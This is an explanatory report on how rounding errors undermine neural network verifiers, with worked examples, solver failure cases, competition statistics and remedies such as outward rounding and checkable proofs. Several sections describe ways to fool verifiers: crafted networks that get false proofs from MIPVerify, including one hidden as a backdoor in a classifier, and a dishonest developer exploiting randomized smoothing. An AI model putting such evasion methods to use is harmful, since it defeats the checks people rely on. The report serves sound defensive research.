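# Numerical soundness in neural network verification: proofs about real numbers and networks that run in machine arithmetic

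## What does a neural network verifier prove, and about which arithmetic?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs instead of testing them on sample inputs. A verifier takes a network and a property, for example that no small change to a given photograph alters its predicted label. It then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

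Nearly all of these proofs concern a function on the real numbers. The program that runs the network can represent only finitely many numbers, so it rounds the result of almost every operation and computes a slightly different function. Numerical soundness is the question of whether a property proved for the real-number function also holds for the program.

### Networks, margins and robustness

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Layer ℓ multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function φ to each entry:

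z_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ)

Most verification research concerns networks whose hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into polyhedra and the network is a linear function on each one. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class.

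An input x is robust at radius ε when every x′ within distance ε of x receives the same class as x. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this definition with Euclidean distance; other work often uses ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate. Robustness follows if the margin over every competing class stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε. The property covers only the neighbourhood of one input and can hold even if the network misclassifies that input, so researchers usually report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies.

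Robustness is one case of a more general verification problem, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) state in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* as deciding whether, for every input x, a precondition P(x) implies a postcondition Q on the network's output. In one ACAS Xu property, the precondition is that an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the postcondition is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

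A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what the tools do. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use one with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and hidden neurons

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)  and  b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0).

The network's output is −a − b, and the task is to prove that this always exceeds −5. The same network can be read as a classifier that gives class A a constant score of 5 and class B a score of a + b, so the margin of A over B is 5 − a − b. At the point (0, 0), both neurons output zero and the margin is 5. That point is robust at ℓ∞ radius 2 because the margin stays positive throughout the square where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. The two neurons receive opposite inputs, so at most one is active at a time and a + b equals |x₁ + x₂|. This is at most 4 in the square, so the margin is at least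 1.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it certifies nothing, and one that always answers "robust" is complete because it certifies everything. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), explains the difference in terms of errors. A sound verifier misses no violations but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms but may miss violations. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. According to the survey, designers want soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time, but in practice they give up one of them. Early tools accepted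 longer running times, while many later ones gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

Papers use these terms differently. Bunel and colleagues reserve "complete" for algorithms that report all correct properties, which other writers would call "sound and complete", and they reserve "unsound" for methods that can only find violations. We use the definitions at the start of the previous paragraph.

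### How the main kinds of verifier work

Bound propagation carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound. For the toy network, x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4. These bounds allow a + b to be as large as 8 and the margin as low as −3, so they don't prove that the margin is positive. Interval arithmetic doesn't track the fact that a and b cannot both be large. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep more of that information by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs. When t is between −4 and 4, ReLU(t) is at most t/2 + 2. Adding the upper bounds for a and b gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 + (−x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2. The inputs cancel, so a + b is at most 4 and the margin is at least 1, which is its exact minimum. The inputs don't usually cancel so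 completely. In deep networks the slack in the linear bounds accumulates, and the method remains incomplete.

Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programming search for a counterexample. The verifier combines the network's equations with the negation of the property, here a + b ≥ 5, and a solver searches for values that satisfy all of them at once. If there are none, the property holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations. A mixed-integer program encodes the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron, writing t for x₁ + x₂, the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ 4δ and a ≤ t + 4(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces a to be zero, and δ = 1 forces a to equal t. An optimiser can then minimise the margin over all inputs and all choices of δ,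 and for the toy network it would return 1. In theory, both encodings are sound and complete. The constants 4 and −4 come from an earlier round of bound propagation, so in practice these methods overlap with bound propagation.

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splits. When the bounds on a region are inconclusive, the algorithm splits the region, bounds each piece separately and discards the pieces on which the property is proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (a 2024 paper on the probabilistic version of the problem) describes branching as the step that turns incomplete bound propagation into a complete method. In the toy example, plain intervals are enough to prove the property once the square is cut into four quarters. Where both inputs are positive, a is at most 4 and b is 0; where x₁ is positive and x₂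 negative, each neuron is at most 2; the other two quarters mirror these. The algorithm can also split on a neuron, treating the active and inactive cases of one ReLU separately. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this and bounds many cases in parallel. Branch and bound is now the dominant approach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors, took first place in the field's annual competition in 2026.

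Lipschitz certification replaces the search with a single inequality. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin bounds how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input, so a point is robust at radius ε whenever its margin exceeds L·ε. The usual way to obtain L is to multiply bounds on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the toy network, these bounds are 2 for the hidden layer and √2 for the output layer, which gives L ≈ 2.83 and certifies (0, 0) up to a Euclidean radius of about 1.77. The true robust radius is about 3.54, twice as large, so the method is incomplete. However, the check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray points out that the code is small enough to be formally proved correct.

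### Floating-point numbers

The examples so far used exact arithmetic, but computers mostly use floating point, which represents a number as s × 2ᵉ, where the signed significand s holds the digits and the exponent e sets the scale. A float32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits, and an implicit leading 1 brings the precision p to 24 bits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 1 and 2 it is 2⁻²³, and between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it is 2, so odd whole numbers in that range have no float32 representation.

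| Format | Exponent bits | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite value | First whole number it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 11 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2⁵³ + 1 |
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,217 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 | 2,049 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 257 |

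Of the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 has the range of float32 but less precision, while float16 has more precision than bfloat16 but a much smaller range.

When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the default rule in the IEEE 754 standard picks the nearer one, and in a tie the one whose last bit is zero. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one such rounding can introduce. Murray uses the standard model of this error, in which the computed result of an operation ∘ on x and y is

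(x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η,  with |δ| ≤ u.

The term η covers results very close to zero. Once the exponent reaches its minimum, the format represents smaller numbers as subnormals, which have fewer significant bits. No relative bound holds there, so the model uses an absolute bound instead (2⁻¹⁵⁰ for float32). Only multiplication and division need this term. Some runtimes replace subnormal results with zero, which changes the absolute bound. The model does not apply when a result overflows to infinity.

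A relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in one operation can lead to a much larger relative error in the final result. An example is the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right in float32. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between the adjacent float32 numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. Float64 can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so it gives the correct answer, 1. In float32, the addition has a relative error no larger than u and the subtraction is exact, but the subtraction removes the large term, so the rounding error is as large as the correct answer.

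The order of the terms also matters, and the same sum gives 1 in float32 when written as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Float64 has the same problem at 2⁵³. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the computed value of a sum can change with the order of evaluation. Each neuron in a network computes a sum of this kind, often with hundreds of terms, and the numerical library determines how they are grouped. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) builds attacks on verifiers from neurons that compute little more than the sum above.

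### Two verification problems

"The network satisfies the property" can therefore mean two things. Szász and colleagues write both out. Let D be the set of all real-valued inputs within ε of the chosen input, and let f(x) be the vector of margins that the real-arithmetic model, the network as an exact mathematical function, produces on x. The real-arithmetic problem is to prove:

**for all x in D: f(x) ≥ 0.**

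The deployed network runs in a deployment environment E, which comprises everything that fixes its arithmetic: number format, rounding, evaluation order, libraries and hardware. Let X be the set of inputs that E can represent, and let r(x; E) be the set of all outputs that the network can produce on x in that environment. The deployed problem is to prove:

**for all x in D ∩ X, and for all z in r(x; E): z ≥ 0.**

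The output is a set because some environments can change the order of additions between runs, so the same input can give different results. In a deterministic environment, the set has one member.

Neither statement implies the other. The deployed problem covers fewer inputs, so a real-valued counterexample may lie between representable points and never occur in deployment. Rounding can also change the outputs, so a margin that is slightly positive in exact arithmetic may become negative. A small negative margin may round to zero, which Szász and colleagues count as safe, whereas Murray requires the margin to be strictly positive. The weights can also differ if the deployed format cannot represent those in the mathematical model.

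Both statements are true for the toy network, but the one about the deployed network needs its own argument. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and 4 is representable in every format in the table, so the rounded value of x₁ + x₂ still lies between −4 and 4. The second neuron receives exactly the negative of the first one's input, so one of the two outputs zero. The network therefore computes 5 minus a number no larger than 4, and the result is still at least 1 after rounding. Since X is finite, checking every input would also work in principle, but float32 has about two billion values between −2 and 2 and the network takes two of them, so there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs to check.

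A verifier has theoretical soundness if its certificates are true of the real-arithmetic model, and practical soundness if they are true of every output the deployed network can produce. A false certificate is a robustness certificate that the deployed network violates on some allowed input. Completeness also has a theoretical and a practical version. Szász and colleagues note the odd result that a plain search for adversarial inputs is complete for the deployed problem if it runs the deployed code and answers "robust" whenever it finds nothing, but such a search is not sound.

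### Where rounding enters

Murray identifies two places where a certification method has to account for rounding. The first is the verifier's own calculation. Floating-point code computes the bounds and spectral norms described above and solves the linear programs, and an upper bound that is rounded down may no longer be an upper bound. The second is the network's calculation when it runs. This report calls the first verifier rounding and the second execution rounding.

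Verifier rounding threatens theoretical soundness, but it has known remedies. Interval arithmetic can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and a certifier can avoid rounding altogether by computing with exact fractions. Neither remedy addresses execution rounding, because even a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves a theorem only about the real-arithmetic model. Szász and colleagues stress that running the verifier in full precision does not solve the problem for the deployed network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem is real by constructing inputs that refute certificates from two verifiers.

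Because of this distinction, a user cannot tell from the phrase "floating-point sound" alone which of the two problems a tool has solved. Szász and colleagues report that DeepZ and DeepPoly are both claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, and classify this as theoretical soundness, meaning that the tools correctly bound the exact output despite rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's competition entry, which finished third in 2026, is claimed to be floating-point sound on ordinary processors, but no such claim is made for its graphics-processor mode.

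### Which problem the tools address

For most of the field's history, verifiers have proved properties of networks in real arithmetic, largely to save computation. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) distinguishes three readings of a network, as a function on real numbers, as a float32 program and as an 8-bit integer program, and notes that robustness under the real-number reading does not imply robustness of the float32 program. It adds that methods for exact floating-point semantics were extremely inefficient, so researchers verified the real-number network and assumed that rounding errors were negligible.

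The standard file formats did little to expose that assumption. Tools read networks in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models, and properties in a companion language called VNN-LIB. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) observes that such formats hide most details of the final implementation, including numerical optimisations. ONNX also has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues cite its documentation for the convolution operator, which defines the operation in one sentence of plain English. That sentence is too imprecise to specify a real-valued function, let alone an order of summation.

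*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the property language, requires users to declare a type for every network input and output. A query typed `float32` refers to the network's floating-point meaning. By typing a query `real`, the user explicitly lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running program. Roy and colleagues could have ruled real-valued solvers non-compliant, but many existing tools work that way, so they chose a visible label and a path for migration. The label specifies what a certificate is supposed to mean, but it does not provide a method for proving the `float32` version, which still depends on someone defining what an ONNX file computes, bit by bit.

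The 2026 competition involved both meanings, because many entrants prove properties of the real-arithmetic model while the organisers judge counterexamples by running the network. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers evaluate it with a fixed version of one runtime on a CPU. If the computed output violates the property outright, the counterexample overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample does not count against a competitor's proof.

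A verifier with a correct real-arithmetic proof could therefore lose 150 points, where a correct answer earns 10, because of a counterexample that exists only in that runtime's rounding. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Specifying the software makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, but they acknowledge that another implementation of the same network might decide those cases differently.

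## How can rounding inside the verifier produce a false proof?

The competition's rule on counterexamples can penalise a verifier whose proof is correct for the real-arithmetic model. But verifiers also certify some properties that are false even in exact arithmetic. Rounding inside the verifier can cause this, as can ordinary programming errors, and it is hard to tell from the outside which one produced a wrong answer.

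### Solver tolerances

Many verifiers pass their hardest subproblems to a general-purpose solver for linear or mixed-integer programs. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and a mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. The usual solvers compute in float64, where rounding can prevent a constraint from holding exactly. They therefore accept a point if it violates no constraint by more than a tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶, and they treat a value as whole if it lies within about 10⁻⁵ of a whole number.

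On its own, this tolerance can lead to false counterexamples rather than false proofs, because looser constraints admit extra points. In the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, the constraint a ≤ Uδ forces the neuron's output a to zero when δ = 0, where U is an upper bound on that output. If U is 10⁶ and the solver treats δ = 10⁻⁵ as zero, the neuron can output 10 while it is supposedly off. A user can catch a false counterexample by running the network on the reported input, but can't check a false proof this way because it doesn't come with an input.

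False proofs can arise when the solver applies a tolerance to its stopping test. The simplex method for linear programs moves from corner to corner of the feasible region until it can't improve the objective by changing any one of the variables it is free to move. In practice, it stops when every available rate of improvement is below a tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, one hidden neuron h = ReLU(2 × 10⁷ · x), and a margin of 1 − 10⁻⁷ · h. The network is unsafe, because at x = 1 the neuron outputs 2 × 10⁷ and the margin is −1. Now suppose the solver starts at x = 0, where the margin is 1, and treats h as the free variable, with x determined by h. Raising h by one unit lowers the margin by 10⁻⁷, which is below the solver's tolerance. The solver therefore stops and reports a minimum margin of 1, and the verifier answers "safe". If the solver had measured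 the improvement per unit of x, it would have found a rate of 2 and continued to the true minimum. Commercial solvers rescale and simplify a problem first, and would probably get one this small right. But their tolerances then apply to the rescaled problem, and the user has little control over how it relates to the original.

By stopping early, the solver also accepts a violated constraint. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solutions prove bounds on the original. The rate of improvement that remains when the solver stops is the amount by which the dual solution violates one of the dual's constraints. In the example, the solver accepted a violation of 10⁻⁷, which the range of h magnified to an error of 2 in the bound.

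### An attack on a complete verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, that a complete verifier can fail in practice. They tested MIPVerify, which encodes ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs and in theory decides every query correctly. They ran it with three solvers, the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, on small networks designed so that a large weight ω had to cancel exactly. For each combination of 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and 500 values of a second parameter, they checked whether the input 0.75 had an adversarial example anywhere in the valid range from 0 to 1. MIPVerify reported every time, with all three solvers, that no adversarial example existed, although there always was one.

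Weights of that size are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues repeated the test with the large weight spread over 20 or 50 layers. MIPVerify again failed on every network with ω above 2⁵⁴. At 2⁵⁴, it failed with all three solvers on 92% to 99% of the networks, depending on the second parameter. They also attached such a network to an ordinary image classifier as a backdoor, and the verifier did not detect it.

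These certificates were false even for the network computed in real arithmetic, so MIPVerify lacked even theoretical soundness. The adversarial inputs exist in exact arithmetic, and they are also adversarial when the network runs in float64, provided that each neuron adds its bias last. The solver adds the same numbers in an order that depends on its internal heuristics, which are usually secret in commercial products. According to Zombori and colleagues, verifiers based on linear programming generally use floating point, as MIPVerify does, without any hard guarantee of precision, and two other tools, Reluplex and nnenum, use it for efficiency.

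The attack requires someone to design the network, and the researchers found that perturbing the weights very slightly defeats the attack. They conjecture that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

### Inflated radii

Some certifiers return the largest radius they can prove, and if rounding pushes the result up, the certificate covers points that it shouldn't. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied this first on linear classifiers, which predict one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

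R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This formula includes no safety margin, so any upward error in the computed radius makes the certificate false. The attack moves from x towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors to find one that changes the prediction.

The attacker has to measure the perturbation to judge whether such a search has succeeded, and that calculation rounds too. Jin and colleagues therefore used two standards. The weak standard requires the perturbation's length, as computed by ordinary floating-point code, to be no greater than the certified radius. The strong one requires the same of a guaranteed upper bound on the true length. On random linear classifiers, the success rate levelled off at around 50% under the weak standard and 5% under the strong one. On 45 linear classifiers that they trained to separate pairs of handwritten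 digits, the highest rates were 23.24% under the weak standard and 0.16% under the strong one.

For neural networks, they report only results that meet the weak standard. β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, certified 53 of 2,078 radii within which the attack had found an adversarial image, on a network with a single hidden neuron. A verifier built on Gurobi did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images on a conventionally trained network with 100 hidden neurons. Some of those perturbations may be slightly longer than the certified radius, so the true number of false certificates may be lower than these counts. The attack also moved in steps of 10⁻⁵ and stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so a very small error in the solver would have been enough to produce these certificates.

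Subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't prevent false proofs in general, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, and they could still attack some classifiers after subtracting 0.1.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies networks that are too large for other methods by replacing the network with a vote. Given a base classifier F, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that F predicts most often. If F predicts that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

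σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A certifier estimates p from samples, typically 100,000 of them, and accepts a small chance of error, such as 0.1%.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that randomized smoothing can give a one-line classifier a false certificate. The classifier takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if the result equals x exactly and 0 otherwise. Around the point 210/255, with σ = 0.5, the noisy inputs all gave 1, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. The point 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of the noisy inputs around it gave 1, so the smoothed classifier returned 0 there.

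The failure comes from the way the certifier generates noisy inputs. The classifier's own rounding doesn't explain it, because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including one that rounds. In theory, the noisy inputs around two nearby points overlap heavily, so votes at one point provide information about the other. In floating point, adding noise to a number and rounding leaves a trace of the original number in the last bits of the result, and for images these traces accumulate. Voráček and Hein took a typical image of 3,072 values and a second image differing from it by at most 2/255 in any value. They estimated that the probability that a noisy copy of the first could also have come from the second was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

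They then divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into two classes and built a classifier for them. The usual procedure certified all of the first 1,000 test images at radius 3, although every one had an adversarial example within distance 1. On ordinary trained classifiers they found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones, so the practical danger they describe is a dishonest developer who wants to pass a certification test.

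Their repair rounds each noisy image to whole pixel values before the classifier sees it. The possible noisy values then form a finite list, so the certifier can compute their probabilities to any precision and draw from the list directly, without adding floating-point noise. The only randomness the method needs is a source of fair coin tosses. If the certifier reuses one set of noise for all images, certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for each image, it takes 31.70 seconds, and for the larger ImageNet photographs the time rises from 8.65 to 129 seconds. On the one-line classifier, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

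### Wrong answers from current tools

All of these failures involved inputs or networks that someone had searched for or designed. The annual competition gives a broader picture, although it doesn't separate the causes. Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the main track in 2026, leaving out the five tools with no penalties:

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
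| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The last column counts both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes part of its result to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. SobolBox answers "safe" after a sampling search, and its developer calls those answers unsound. The competition report gives no cause for the others. The column may also omit false proofs, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

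Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed that weakness in *SoundnessBench* by building problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted points while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports any of these problems as safe is therefore wrong.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave wrong answers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified violated properties on two of the four networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image with its mean. The 2023 version of Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, certified all ten planted problems on one network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong answers, but neither could handle the transformers.

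The first failure came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools used. It computed wrong bounds when neighbouring pooling patches overlapped, because its method was valid only for patches that don't. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic programs, which could mean a numerical problem or a programming error. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had already reported every instance of a transformer benchmark as verified, a result that later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver.

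The competition has since adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every property was violated, so any proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and several tools proved 14 of them safe. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one.

The only failure here with a firm diagnosis came from a programming error, and nobody has similarly traced a competition result to rounding. The benchmark may also be better at exposing programming errors than rounding errors. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the decision boundary in two networks and found averages of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. These distances are thousands of times the unit roundoff of float32, so a verifier with small rounding errors could still answer correctly.

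### Rounding outward

The simplest numerical remedy is outward rounding, a form of interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in float32, the addition gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and the subtraction gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the exact answer, 1.

Jin and colleagues prove that a certifier sound in real arithmetic stays sound if it performs every operation this way and returns the lower end of the radius. When they applied the method to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero under both standards. They did not test the method on neural networks. It requires extra computation and gives wider bounds, since the intervals accumulate every rounding error in its worst direction.

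The guarantee also requires outward rounding at every step. The interval-based verifier ReluVal was designed to compute reliable bounds, but Zombori and colleagues point out that its published version was not completely reliable because it used ordinary floating point for the coefficients of its linear expressions.

### A safe bound from an unreliable solver

Rewriting a commercial solver in interval arithmetic is impractical, but Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, showed that a verifier can extract a rigorous bound from an approximate solution. Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable xᵢ between known limits lᵢ and uᵢ. Choose any vector y of non-negative multipliers, one per constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding them up gives

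y·(Ax) ≥ y·b.

Now let r = c − Aᵀy, the part of the objective that the multipliers fail to account for. Then

c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + r·x.

Since xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the product rᵢxᵢ is at least the smaller of rᵢlᵢ and rᵢuᵢ. Therefore

**c·x ≥ y·b + Σᵢ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).**

The derivation doesn't depend on how y was computed, so the verifier can take the solver's approximate multipliers, set any negative ones to zero, and evaluate the right-hand side with outward rounding. Poor multipliers make the bound weaker but never false. Equality constraints work the same way, except that their multipliers may have either sign.

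In the earlier example, the solver stopped with a multiplier of zero and left r = −10⁻⁷ for the variable h, which ranges from 0 to 2 × 10⁷. The sum contributes −2, so the safe lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, and the verifier no longer certifies the network.

The same inequality can prove that a problem has no solution. With c = 0, the left-hand side is zero, so a positive right-hand side is a contradiction. A verifier needs this kind of proof when it checks whether any input violates the property.

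The calculation adds roughly one multiplication by the matrix A, which is little work compared with solving the program. However, the bound requires reliable finite limits on the variables. Wide limits also magnify harmless residuals. With an upper limit of 2 × 10⁹ on h, for example, the correction would be −200. In a mixed-integer program, the verifier must repeat the calculation for every branch that the search discards, and it must also justify any simplification the solver made beforehand. MIPVerify, for instance, first bounds the input of each ReLU and fixes the output at zero if the bounds rule out a positive input. An unreliable bound at that stage can remove a neuron that affects the result.

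### Exact solvers and checkable proofs

An exact solver avoids tolerances by computing with fractions. This is slow because the numerators and denominators grow as the calculation proceeds, so practical exact solvers usually do most of the search in floating point. They then recompute the candidate solution exactly and continue with higher precision if it fails. In a mixed-integer problem, each discarded branch needs its own exact or safely rounded justification.

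With proof production, the verifier may use any arithmetic, but for every "safe" answer it must output a proof that a simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof production to Marabou. The proof is a tree of case splits on the ReLUs. At each leaf, it supplies multipliers that combine the remaining constraints into a contradiction, as in the safe bound with c = 0. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that each contradiction is real. The researchers reported that, on the ACAS Xu benchmark, proof production succeeded in almost all cases with little overhead. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, then wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that the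 checking uses exact arithmetic.

A checker of this kind can catch rounding errors and mistakes in the search, but it doesn't check the constraints themselves. If the tool that translates the network into constraints misreads a pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, the proof can be valid but apply to the wrong network. Zhou and colleagues also object that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and can't be used to test others. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "safe" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

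### A verified certifier and its most expensive step

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved a whole Lipschitz certifier correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about a program's code. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculation introduces no uncontrolled rounding.

The difficult step is finding an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, written ‖M‖₂ for a weight matrix M. If the certifier underestimates the norm, the radius it computes is too large. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the true value from below, so it is unsuitable. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is always an upper bound, but a loose one. On the networks that Murray studied, such simple formulas overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor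 of 4 to 16. Multiplied across the layers, the overestimate reached a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which would have made every certificate vacuous.

Gram iteration tightens the Frobenius bound without losing its direction. It starts with A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

A_k = A_(k−1)ᵀ A_(k−1).

Each step squares the spectral norm, so after n steps

‖M‖₂ = ‖A_n‖₂^(1/2ⁿ) ≤ ‖A_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The repeated square roots shrink the overestimate. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm gives a bound of about 1.414. One iteration lowers the bound to 1.189, two lower it to 1.091, and twelve lower it to 1.00008.

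Tobler and colleagues ran this iteration in exact rational arithmetic, rounding the numbers to a bounded precision after each step and adding the resulting error to the bound. The computation is needed only once per network, but it took tens of hours for the first layer of their CIFAR-10 model, which has 3,072 inputs.

Murray moves the expensive matrix product into float64 and keeps track of what rounding does to it. Suppose the computer returns N instead of the exact product AᵀA, and a standard error formula guarantees that the difference has Frobenius norm at most ξ. The algorithm divides N by a scale factor c to prevent overflow and rounds the result to a float64 matrix A′, measuring a second error of at most t. By the triangle inequality,

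‖A‖₂² = ‖AᵀA‖₂ ≤ c · (‖A′‖₂ + t + ξ/c).

Once the algorithm has an upper bound on ‖A′‖₂, it substitutes that bound into the right-hand side and takes the square root, rounded up, to get an upper bound on ‖A‖₂. It applies this rule backwards from the last iterate to the original matrix. Every error term is added, so the result can't fall below the true norm. The errors are also small. For sums of 3,072 terms in float64, the relative part of ξ is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of ‖A‖_F².

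The precomputation is faster because the matrix product, whose work grows with the cube of the layer's width, now runs at hardware speed, and exact fractions handle only the bookkeeping. Murray reports that the time fell from tens of hours to minutes. Using the smaller of MᵀM and MMᵀ, which both give the same norm, reduces it further. For the CIFAR-10 layer, which has 512 outputs, this cuts the time from minutes to seconds.

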